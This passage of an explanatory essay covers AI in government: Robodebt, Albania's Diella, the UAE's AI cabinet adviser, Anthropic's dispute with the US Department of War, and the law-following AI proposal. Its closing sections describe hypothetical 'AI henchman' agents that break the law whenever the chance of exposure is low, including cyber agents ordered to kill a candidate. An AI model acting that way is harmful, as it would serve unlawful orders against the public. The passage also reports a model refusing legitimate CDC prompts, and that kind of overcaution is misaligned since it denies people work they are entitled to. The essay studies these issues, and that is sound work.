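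The objection is right about how the scheme survived, but it is weaker on why the scheme did harm, because parliament could have changed the law to allow averaging. The Royal Commission thought such a change would have met strong opposition, since it would have altered people's entitlements retrospectively. If parliament had passed it anyway, the person in the first example would still have received a bill for A$5,850 after declaring every dollar correctly. A legal limit built into a system can stop it from breaking the law, but not from doing harm under a cruel law. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule, for example, did much of its damage with the approval of the courts.

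Robodebt failed at both direct and social alignment. It did not deliver the savings that ministers wanted, so it was badly specified even from their point of view. Delivering those savings would not have helped the people it wrongly billed. A more accurate statement of what ministers wanted would not have protected recipients either, because Morrison had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop" and the budget measured success in dollars. That part of the failure was both political and a failure of specification, since the politicians had chosen the objective.

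The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments attach legal advice to budget proposals, explain automated decisions in plain language, and publish the rules behind them. It also recommended that an independent body audit those decisions for fairness and bias. Publishing the rule would have let many recipients check it against their own payslips. Publication would help less with a model like the Dutch one, because even the officials who used it couldn't explain its scores. An auditor would have to compare how often the model flagged different groups.

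Neither measure would be enough if a department could ignore the results. Australian law already required the government to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions when administering social security. But Robodebt's managers applied each ruling only to the person who had won it and kept sending the same kind of bill to everyone else.

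## AI systems with a place in government: Albania's Diella and the UAE's cabinet adviser

Robodebt operated inside a government department, and an inquiry could name the official who was responsible, at least on paper, for each decision about it. In 2025, two governments announced AI systems with public roles of their own. Albania presented a virtual minister for public procurement, the buying of goods, services and building work with public money. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula, said that an AI system would join its cabinet as an advisory member. Much of what the two governments have announced has not been confirmed.

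### A chatbot with a ministerial title

Albania's Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). It helped people use e-Albania, the state's online portal. AKSHI, the government's IT agency, developed Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still runs it. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama made the chatbot minister of state for artificial intelligence, although ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) notes that it has no ministry building, staff or budget.

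Diella's only confirmed use is still helping people on the portal. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* covers a government presentation in November 2026. It gives totals of more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents, and describes procurement as a new task. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told the German broadcaster DW that there is no public evidence that Diella makes decisions autonomously.

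Rama had promised much more. In September 2025, The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders* reported that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders, and AP quoted Rama's promise that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". He has since narrowed the role. In El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*, from February 2026, he says that the government is delegating only fast data processing, not final decisions. When he launched a new procurement model on 17 November 2026, the official summary in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* said that people would still make the decisions. Yet six days earlier, the headline of 24 Orë's *Rama* said he was aiming for a procurement process run entirely through AI.

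Both statements could be true if software did everything except sign the contract, which seems to be the plan. In his November speech, Rama said that Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers to keep a virtual file on every business. It would also oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. The official who signs would then choose from a list that those steps had already shaped.

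Officials have given different dates for bringing AI into procurement. According to ABC Color, the head of the Public Procurement Agency said in September 2026 that the project was still in development and that its managers had barely finished the technical specifications. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government page online by early that month, gives the economy minister's target as autumn "of next year", which means autumn 2027 if the page dates from 2026. On 7 October, the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) quoted the same minister as saying that AI would enter procurement that autumn. In November, fourteen months after promising corruption-free tenders, Rama said that the government was ready to start building the new electronic system.

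### Who answers for a virtual minister

Article 3 of the president's September 2025 decree makes Rama directly responsible for Diella, according to Tirana Times (2025). Analysts who spoke to AP read the arrangement as giving him authority "for the creation and functioning" of the system. The president did not describe the role as a ministerial post.

The decree makes Rama politically responsible, so parliament can question him about Diella and vote him out. It does much less for a firm that loses a contract because the system misread its file. That firm needs to know which official had a duty to check the file, and needs a court or review body that can reopen the award. ABC Color reports that the government never named a specific person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and quotes Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, who thinks it should name one.

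The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment unconstitutional. Its politicians asked whether the police would arrest the programmer if the minister made a mistake or helped a fraud, and the party has taken the question of responsibility to the Constitutional Court. The government replied in parliament with a video of the avatar. According to Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, which summarises a New York Times report, the script presented Diella as "hurt" by the argument that it is not a human being, which doesn't settle whom a losing bidder could sue.

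Albania is a candidate to join the European Union, whose AI Act treats AI tools for public decisions as high-risk and requires human oversight, transparency and an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* points out that these duties do not yet bind Albania. The Albanian government could show good faith by adopting them early.

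### The agency behind the minister

In December 2025 Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime placed AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest. Prosecutors allege that the agency's managers took bribes for rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group that won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, says that no court had convicted anyone by September 2026 and that the development of Diella was not among the suspect tenders. There is no sign that anyone has used Diella itself for irregularities.

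Even so, the case shows how much the promise of an incorruptible minister depends on the people who maintain the system. AKSHI reports directly to the prime minister, Anliker notes in the Swiss newspaper NZZ. A *New York Times* article carried by Alfapress relays the worry that someone could program such a minister to ignore some evidence of corruption or rely on inaccurate data. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, replied that "only time will tell" and pointed out that the government had not interfered in the investigation of the agency. That counts in the government's favour, but Rama has resisted lifting the immunity of the deputy prime minister, whom prosecutors accuse in a separate case of breaking the rules on equal treatment in tenders.

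El País reports that the allegations in the case include the kidnapping and intimidation of a technology businessman to make him withdraw from a public tender. If that happened, no system for evaluating bids could have prevented it, because even a perfectly impartial system would have awarded the contract to the best of the remaining bidders.

### What "free of corruption" leaves out

Freedom from corruption limits how a government buys things, but it doesn't determine what the government should buy or from whom. A ministry could meet this requirement by choosing suppliers by lottery, since nobody can bribe a fair draw, or by buying nothing.

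Suppose a ministry wants to resurface a road and receives four bids, all of them honest:

| Bidder | Price (€ million) | Years before the road needs replacing | Local jobs | Share of the country's road contracts already held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arben | 8 | 8 | 50 | 25% |
| Besa | 12 | 16 | 70 | 50% |
| Coast | 11 | 10 | 150 | 20% |
| Drin | 10 | 10 | 60 | 0% |

Arben is the cheapest. Besa's road lasts longest and costs least per year of use, at €0.75 million. Coast would employ the most local people. Drin is a newcomer, so hiring it would make the ministry less dependent on the established firms next time. Any of the four could win without anyone taking a bribe.

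To choose by formula, the ministry can give the best bid on each criterion 100 points and the worst 0, place the others in proportion between them, and then weight the criteria:

| Weight on price, durability, jobs, competition | Arben | Besa | Coast | Drin | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% | 65 | 22 | 36 | 46 | Arben |
| 20%, 60%, 10%, 10% | 25 | 62 | 36 | 36 | Besa |
| 25% each | 37.5 | 30 | 52.5 | 46.3 | Coast |
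| 40%, 10%, 10%, 40% | 60 | 12 | 46.5 | 63.5 | Drin |

An AI system could apply any of these rows impartially, but it can't work out the weights from an instruction to be free of corruption. A treasury under pressure might want the first row, while a region with high unemployment might want something closer to the third. The choice is political, and a parliament or an elected council can make it before the bids arrive.

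A corrupt bidder can even exploit the formula. In the first row, which favours low prices, Coast could win by persuading a friendly firm to submit a hopeless bid of €24 million that is neither the best nor the worst on any other criterion. As the most expensive bid, it would set the bottom of the price scale, so the gap between Arben and Coast on price would shrink from 75 points to about 19. Coast's total would rise to 69.75, while Arben's would stay at 65. The ministry would pay €3 million more for the road, even though the software had made no mistake. The formula violates Arrow's independence condition because a bid that nobody would choose can change the winner.

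A ministry could fix this flaw by scoring prices on a scale it sets in advance. It would then have to watch for other tricks, such as a specification that only one firm can meet, or rival firms agreeing on who will bid low. Either way, the bribe or the agreement comes before the evaluation begins.

Measuring success is no easier, because people hide corruption and a government has to rely on proxies. In his November speech, Rama said that negotiated awards without competition had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the latest full year, and that single-bidder contracts made up 23% of the Albanian total, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. A fall that large in awards without competition is probably a real improvement. But Coast's sham bid would lower the single-bidder share, and so would any cartel that submitted several bids. A system that learned to improve these numbers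 would not necessarily reduce corruption.

### An adviser in the UAE cabinet

The UAE has announced a more modest role for its system, but across much more of government. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that the National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the Ministerial Development Council, which prepares policy for the cabinet, and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle* lists its tasks as supporting the councils' decisions, analysing them in real time, giving technical advice and making policies more efficient. The announcement does not give the system power to make decisions itself.

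Efficiency is the closest thing to an objective in that list, and it measures how few resources a government uses to reach a goal that somebody else has chosen. The official announcements don't specify who built or maintains the system, what data it uses, or how it should weigh growth against wages or citizens' interests against those of foreign workers. They also don't specify whether ministers must respond to its advice, whether anyone records that advice, or who is responsible if it is wrong.

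There is little independent evidence that the system is used. *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, an article in the trade newsletter Middle East AI News, describes the system as deployed on federal boards since January 2026. But most of the article restates official announcements, and it gives no example of a decision that the system changed. Without examples, people outside the government cannot tell whether the system rewrites policy or only summarises cabinet papers.

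In April 2026 the government announced a second, more ambitious plan to use AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* says that half of the government's sectors, services and operations will switch to such systems within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". In May the cabinet approved a first list of services and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees. These plans and approvals don't show how many services agents now run.

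This plan does have a published measure of success. Over the two years, the government will judge ministers and agency heads on their ability to adopt the technology and how fast they do it. Under the framework described in Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, teams led by those same officials will set the targets and indicators. Suppose an agent that handles residence permits starts refusing valid applications. Switching it off would help the applicants but lower the minister's adoption figures. Robodebt's managers faced a similar conflict once they had promised savings. The framework does call for a phased introduction based on continuous assessment of performance and impact, which would be a good safeguard if the assessors could report failure without damaging their own minister's record.

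### Whose interests the adviser serves

Most UAE residents are foreign nationals, and voters did not choose the cabinet that the system advises. Of the four possible principals, the state and the current government are therefore much easier to identify in the system's instructions than the citizens or the people its advice affects.

The official texts do mention other people. They promise a dignified life for future generations, and the first package of services for AI agents covers citizens, residents, businesses and investors. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* mentions improving services for "all community members". Foreign residents therefore count as users, and a faster permit office will help them as much as anyone, but a policy can still work against them even if the service treats them well.

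Suppose the cabinet of an invented country with 90 foreign residents and 10 citizens is considering longer summer rest breaks for outdoor workers. Each foreign resident would gain 2 units of welfare, and each citizen would lose 10 because building costs would rise. If the cabinet's AI adviser counts everyone equally, the gains total 180 and the losses 100, so it should recommend the breaks, but if it counts only citizens, it should oppose them. It should recommend the breaks only if it gives a foreign resident's welfare more than about 0.56 times the weight of a citizen's. An adviser told to make policy more efficient has to use some such weight, even if nobody has written one down.

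In a democracy, a minister who dislikes the implied weight can at least expect voters to raise it, though foreign residents usually can't vote there either. In the UAE, the main pressure on behalf of foreign workers is that they can leave, much as the richest player in DeepMind's investment game could withhold coins. A country that depends on their labour has a reason to keep them. That pressure helps an engineer with offers from three countries much more than a labourer who borrowed money to pay for the journey.

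An unelected cabinet can still govern in the interest of everyone who lives under it, and an adviser with good data might show ministers harms they would otherwise miss, perhaps including heat injuries on building sites. But outsiders can't check whether this happens, because the government has published neither the advice nor the standard it is based on.

### No relatives to favour

Rama argues for giving software a public role because Albania is "a country of cousins", where everybody knows somebody, while technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and fears no reprisals. Hoxhaj thinks it is too early to judge Diella, but told MIR Online that a mechanism which might reduce corruption is "worth exploring". Antena 3 provides some supporting evidence, reporting that online applications through e-Albania ended an old practice of paying officials for quick documents and appointments. When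 an office issues certificates automatically, no clerk can demand money for them, and a firm that no longer collects papers from a dozen offices deals with fewer clerks who could ask for a bribe. Software can also apply the same rule to every bid, whereas two human evaluators may score the same bid differently.

Most of these benefits come from removing discretion over simple tasks, and none required a ministerial title. For harder decisions, the argument about relatives conflicts with Rama's own assurance that people will make them. If an official makes the final award, the official's relatives still matter. If the system makes it, the evaluator's relatives matter less, but the constitutional objection becomes much stronger. The government can't claim both the full benefit of an impartial machine and the full accountability of a human decision.

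Advice also shifts responsibility in practice. An official who accepts the system's ranking can blame the system if the road breaks up, while one who rejects it has to explain why and may look corrupt. These incentives could turn a recommendation into a decision that nobody admits to making. Kristaqi suggests making a named person legally responsible, but this would work only if that person had the time, information and authority to reject the system's advice.

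Automation largely moves the opportunity for favouritism to whoever configures the system. In the fourth row of the tender table, Drin wins by 63.5 to 60. Moving five percentage points of weight from competition to price gives the contract to Arben by 62.5 to 61. A dishonest firm used to need a willing official for each tender, but in a central system one person with access to the weights could tilt thousands of tenders with what looks like a technical adjustment. This hidden favouritism would be almost impossible to detect from a single award.

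Rama offered a partial answer in November 2026, when he announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said the process would be "manually auditable", so that losing bidders could check every page. That would improve on a minister whose decisions exist only on a screen. For this check to be very useful, a bidder would need the weights as they stood before the bids came in, a record of who had changed them, and the data the system held on each firm.

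A bidder would also need someone independent to complain to. In Albania, the prosecutors who investigated AKSHI were outside the agency and did not rely on its claims. In the UAE, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president and deputy prime minister, oversees the move to AI agents and chairs the renamed ministerial council that supervises how federal bodies use AI. An official who thinks the programme is going too fast would therefore have to complain to the person responsible for completing it.

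## Who sets the limits: Anthropic and the US Department of War

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and the department tried to cut Anthropic off from the defence industry. One federal court has ruled these measures unlawful, but another has upheld Claude's exclusion from defence work.

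### From a contract clause to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic set looser restrictions for the department than for its ordinary customers and allowed it to use Claude for offensive cyber operations. But its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not originally see those limits as a danger. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

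In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers in an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

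On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic also complained that the department's latest contract wording "made virtually no progress" on preventing the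 two uses (Fortune, 2026).

On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the department and some others to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He made the supply chain designation formal on 3 March, under two statutes. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security in a memo, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new contract.

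### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. It later published principles for this work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI said its contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. On paper, these terms are at least as strict as the ones Anthropic had insisted on. OpenAI published them on 8 July, Hegseth's deadline for putting "any lawful use" into every contract.

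The two sets of terms are compatible if OpenAI's limits forbid only what the law or the department's own policy already forbids. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If he is right about the law, a contract that bans such surveillance places no new restriction on the department.

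Amodei thinks some mass surveillance of Americans is legal. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a full picture of anyone's life. OpenAI's published summary leaves open whether its ban covers such purchases and who decides in a disputed case. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", but OpenAI was a competitor that had just won business Anthropic was losing.

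### Contract, filter or training

An AI supplier can limit its customers in several ways, and a government can remove some limits more easily than others:

| Where the limit sits | How it works | How a government can get rid of it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or usage policy | The customer promises not to use the model in certain ways | Negotiate new terms, choose another supplier, or break the promise and risk a lawsuit |
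| Filter | A separate program checks requests or answers and can block them | Ask for a version without the filter, which needs no retraining |
| Training | The model itself tends to refuse certain requests | Ask the supplier to retrain it, or buy a different model |

Anthropic made a special version of Claude for national security customers. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that only the contract limited its use for surveillance and weapons. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic also can't read the department's prompts, or change or switch off a model running on the department's systems. Anthropic might therefore never have known if the department had broken the agreed limits.

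Refusals that come from training are harder for a customer to remove, and they can block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic also enforced its two military limits through safeguards built into its models, which is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding.

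The department later argued that Anthropic might secretly train its own views into a future version of Claude. An installed model can't change, but its replacement can behave differently, and Hegseth's memorandum calls for new models within 30 days of their public release. This deadline leaves little time to test for a hidden refusal. The concern was reasonable, but it applied to every AI supplier. The government conceded in court that Claude's technology was no riskier than that of any other model whose workings are opaque.

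### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that this covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company does not become an adversary by arguing stubbornly and openly about contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

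Michael's account of the danger had also changed. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. Lin thought the official reasons were a pretext, but she left the department free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

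On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his view that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. He rejected the free speech claim, reasoning that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

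Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the act to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and warned that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. Her worry seems well founded, because every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so Katsas's reading of "manipulate" covers all of them. Suppliers' remaining protection is that the secretary must find exclusion necessary and no less intrusive measure reasonably available. The ruling concerned only the department's own supply chain, so it did not restore Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, which Lin had held he had no authority to impose.

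The litigation is unfinished. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power" over contractors. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials supported the request and argued that the department had reached its conclusion first and found the reasons later. On 18 November the government asked the court to deny the request, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

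Two days later the judges had still not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected them to grant a rehearing, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government has also appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides asked the appeals court for the western states to wait for the Washington ruling.

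### Who should draw the line

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but can't remove Amodei. A supplier that decides which lawful operations its product may serve has power over national policy without being accountable to the nation. Seeking the supplier's permission could also delay an officer who has only minutes to respond to an attack. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly objects to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

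This is a convincing reason for the department to buy from someone else, and Amodei accepted that it could do so when he offered to help it change suppliers. It may even justify keeping Claude out of contractors' defence work, but it does not justify forbidding an aircraft manufacturer to use Claude for payroll.

Anthropic's case for its limit on weapons is mainly technical. Amodei says today's models are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepts that such weapons may one day be critical to national defence. A developer usually knows more than its customers about how its model fails. Models in the nuclear benchmark often changed their advice when researchers repeated a question, which also supports his caution.

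Amodei's case against mass surveillance is mainly political, because he considers it incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. Accuracy also matters. Suppose an AI system searches the records of 250 million adults for 1,000 people who are planning an attack. If it finds all 1,000 but also flags one in every thousand innocent people, it will report about 251,000 people, about 250,000 of them innocent. Amodei's objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate system, but he was not elected to decide for the country whether mass surveillance is compatible with democratic values.

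The best reply on his behalf is that "lawful" is less definite than it sounds. Until a court rules, it tends to mean whatever the government's own lawyers will accept. Australian officials ran Robodebt for more than four years before the Solicitor-General's advice led them to end it. Robodebt's victims knew they were affected because they received bills, but people under secret surveillance may never learn enough to sue.

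A third position is that Congress should set the limits. A statute would bind the department and all its suppliers, whereas Anthropic's limits no longer protect anyone if the department switches to another company's model. Legislators would debate the statute in public, and voters could hold them responsible for it. Amodei's complaint that the law has not caught up with AI is a good argument for changing the law. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

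However, Congress may take years to act, and someone has to set the rule until then. "Any lawful use" lets the department do anything Congress has not yet forbidden, while Anthropic's terms ruled out two uses even if Congress had no objection to them. Anthropic's default seems safer for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as an attack by an autonomous weapon, but a temporary ban from Congress would have the same effect and much more authority.

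Foreigners would still have little protection. They might benefit from a limit on autonomous weapons, but Anthropic's surveillance limit covers only Americans, and Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Foreigners also can't vote for Congress and have no contract with the supplier.

### When a government writes the values itself

Governments can also try to control the values that developers train into their models. China did this in its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China must uphold the twelve "core socialist values" that the Communist Party introduced in 2012, which include prosperity, democracy, freedom, the rule of law and patriotism. They must also prevent their models from producing content that incites people to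 overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity.

Chinese regulators do much of their checking before launch. A company whose service could influence public opinion has to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. To pass the tests in a 2024 technical standard, a model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. The questions it should answer included some about China's political system, so a model could not pass by refusing every question about politics.

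The rule leaves out citizens who reject the party's account of these values. Someone who wants competitive elections may believe in democracy and freedom as sincerely as any official, but the party decides what those words mean. A Tibetan who wants independence can't expect a model to argue for it. The regulator invited public comments on a draft and relaxed some requirements, but citizens had no vote on the rule and can't vote out the people who wrote it.

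Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is much narrower because it applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. It requires "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion an example of ideological dogma, and its list of objectionable concepts includes unconscious bias and systemic racism.

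Federal agencies enforce these principles through their contracts. A supplier can show compliance by disclosing its standing instructions to the model, its specifications or its test results. If it breaks the terms and fails to correct the problem, it may have to pay for removing the model. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, but Hegseth's memorandum separately bans models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers and orders officials to create benchmarks for objectivity. The department therefore wanted to limit how suppliers trained their models while also wanting suppliers to stop limiting how it used them.

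Many Americans probably share the general aim. The participants who wrote Anthropic's public constitution also wanted a model that was objective and presented all sides of an issue. But this aim is hard to apply when people disagree about which claims are facts. Suppose a housing official asks a model why banks reject more mortgage applications from black Americans than from white Americans. A truthful answer would discuss income, credit history and the evidence on discrimination. A supplier worried about its contract might have the model omit that evidence, so the answer would look more neutral but be less truthful.

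The order leaves out citizens who think systemic racism is a real problem that the government should study. They can still use a different model at home and vote for a different president, whereas Chinese citizens have no comparable choice. But Congress did not vote on Trump's list of dogmas, and a later president could replace it with another by signing a new order.

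## Law as the limit on a government's AI: the law-following proposal

Executive orders and supply contracts are easy to change, but in a constitutional state neither a president nor a company can rewrite the criminal code alone. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two colleagues propose using the law as the limit on a government's AI. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes government work should refuse to break a core of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gives the order. They are writing about future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, including opening tax files, drafting an indictment or flying a military drone.

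In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) do not want every agent to obey every law. Laws against murder matter more than laws against jaywalking, and an agent that designs leaflets for a national park probably needs no special rule. They are most concerned about agents used in surveillance, investigation, prosecution, policing and prisons. Congress could refuse to fund agents for these jobs until the government had shown, on a set test, that the agents follow the law.

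The law now binds only persons, so it would first have to give AI agents duties. O'Keefe and colleagues propose doing this without giving them rights. They reason that if a knife could notice that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be fair to require the knife to do so.

### The henchman's calculation

The proposal is meant to rule out an "AI henchman", a loyal agent that obeys the law only when breaking it would harm its principal too much. Such an agent would still obey the law often, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped.

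Suppose a minister wants to copy the tax files of the opposition's donors. The files are worth 100 to him, and he would lose 1,000 if he were exposed. If the chance of exposure is 5%, his expected loss is 50, so an AI henchman copies the files. It would refuse only if the chance rose above 10%. A law-following agent ignores the minister's gains and losses. Copying the files is illegal, so it refuses even if nobody could find out.

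Courts could deter the use of AI henchmen by increasing the liability of those caught using them, but this works poorly against a state, because various immunities protect governments and officials from lawsuits. In one of the article's examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a disrespectful prisoner, permanently damaging his eyesight. Under American law, the prisoner can sue a human warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, he could not sue the agent, because the relevant statute covers only persons. The state could also be immune, and the medical staff would have acted in good faith, which could leave him with no one to sue.

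### Officials who can refuse

Rulers who want to break the law have always needed other people's help. A soldier or a clerk may refuse out of conscience, or for fear that a later government will prosecute. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is only 12%. If loyal AI agents replace 15 of them, it rises to 59%, and if agents replace all 20, the order always goes through. Real officials influence each other, because they are encouraged when a colleague refuses and frightened when one is dismissed. But each replacement still removes someone who might have refused.

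In their May 2026 research agenda, *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect other checks to weaken too. Insiders exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib, but developers will have to build government AI systems to keep secrets. Fast agents could also finish an unlawful operation before a court had time to forbid it, and an agent acting online might leave no sign of which government body sent it.

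Civil servants' ability to resist orders also lets them obstruct lawful policies that voters chose. A law-following agent would refuse only illegal orders, which is an advantage for an elected government. But it would restore only part of the check that is lost when it replaces human officials. An official may delay, leak or resign over an order that is cruel but lawful, while a law-following agent would carry it out unless its designers had given it other limits.

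### From an order to a refusal

O'Keefe and colleagues do not specify an exact procedure, but their discussion suggests three steps. The agent finds the law that applies, estimates how likely the act is to be illegal, and then acts, refuses or consults a human lawyer.

Earlier scholars doubted a machine could manage the first step, because they assumed programmers would have to translate each law into code. Language models can read statutes directly, though not perfectly. In one set of legal tests, GPT-4, a 2023 model, applied rules correctly 82% of the time but recalled them correctly only 59%. *Law-Following AI* relies on later models to do better and to look up current law.

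The estimate is harder because it depends on whose reading of the law counts. An agent that trusts its own reading may reach conclusions that no court shares, and thousands of copies acting on them could unsettle the legal order. An agent could instead predict what a court would decide, but it would then have to ignore ways of winning that have nothing to do with legality, such as bribing a judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to grant a pardon.

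An agent that refused whenever it doubted that an action was legal would do very little, so the article allows some legal risk. For example, a legislature could tell agents to act when the chance of illegality is below 5%, refuse when it is above 90%, and refer everything in between to a lawyer.

One of the article's stories involves a plainly illegal order. In 2032, a president facing a tough re-election battle secretly orders a team of military cyber agents to kill her opponent. They hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A law-following team would estimate a nearly 100% chance that the order was illegal and refuse it. The team would refuse even if the president herself were immune from prosecution, because American soldiers would still have a duty to refuse such an order.

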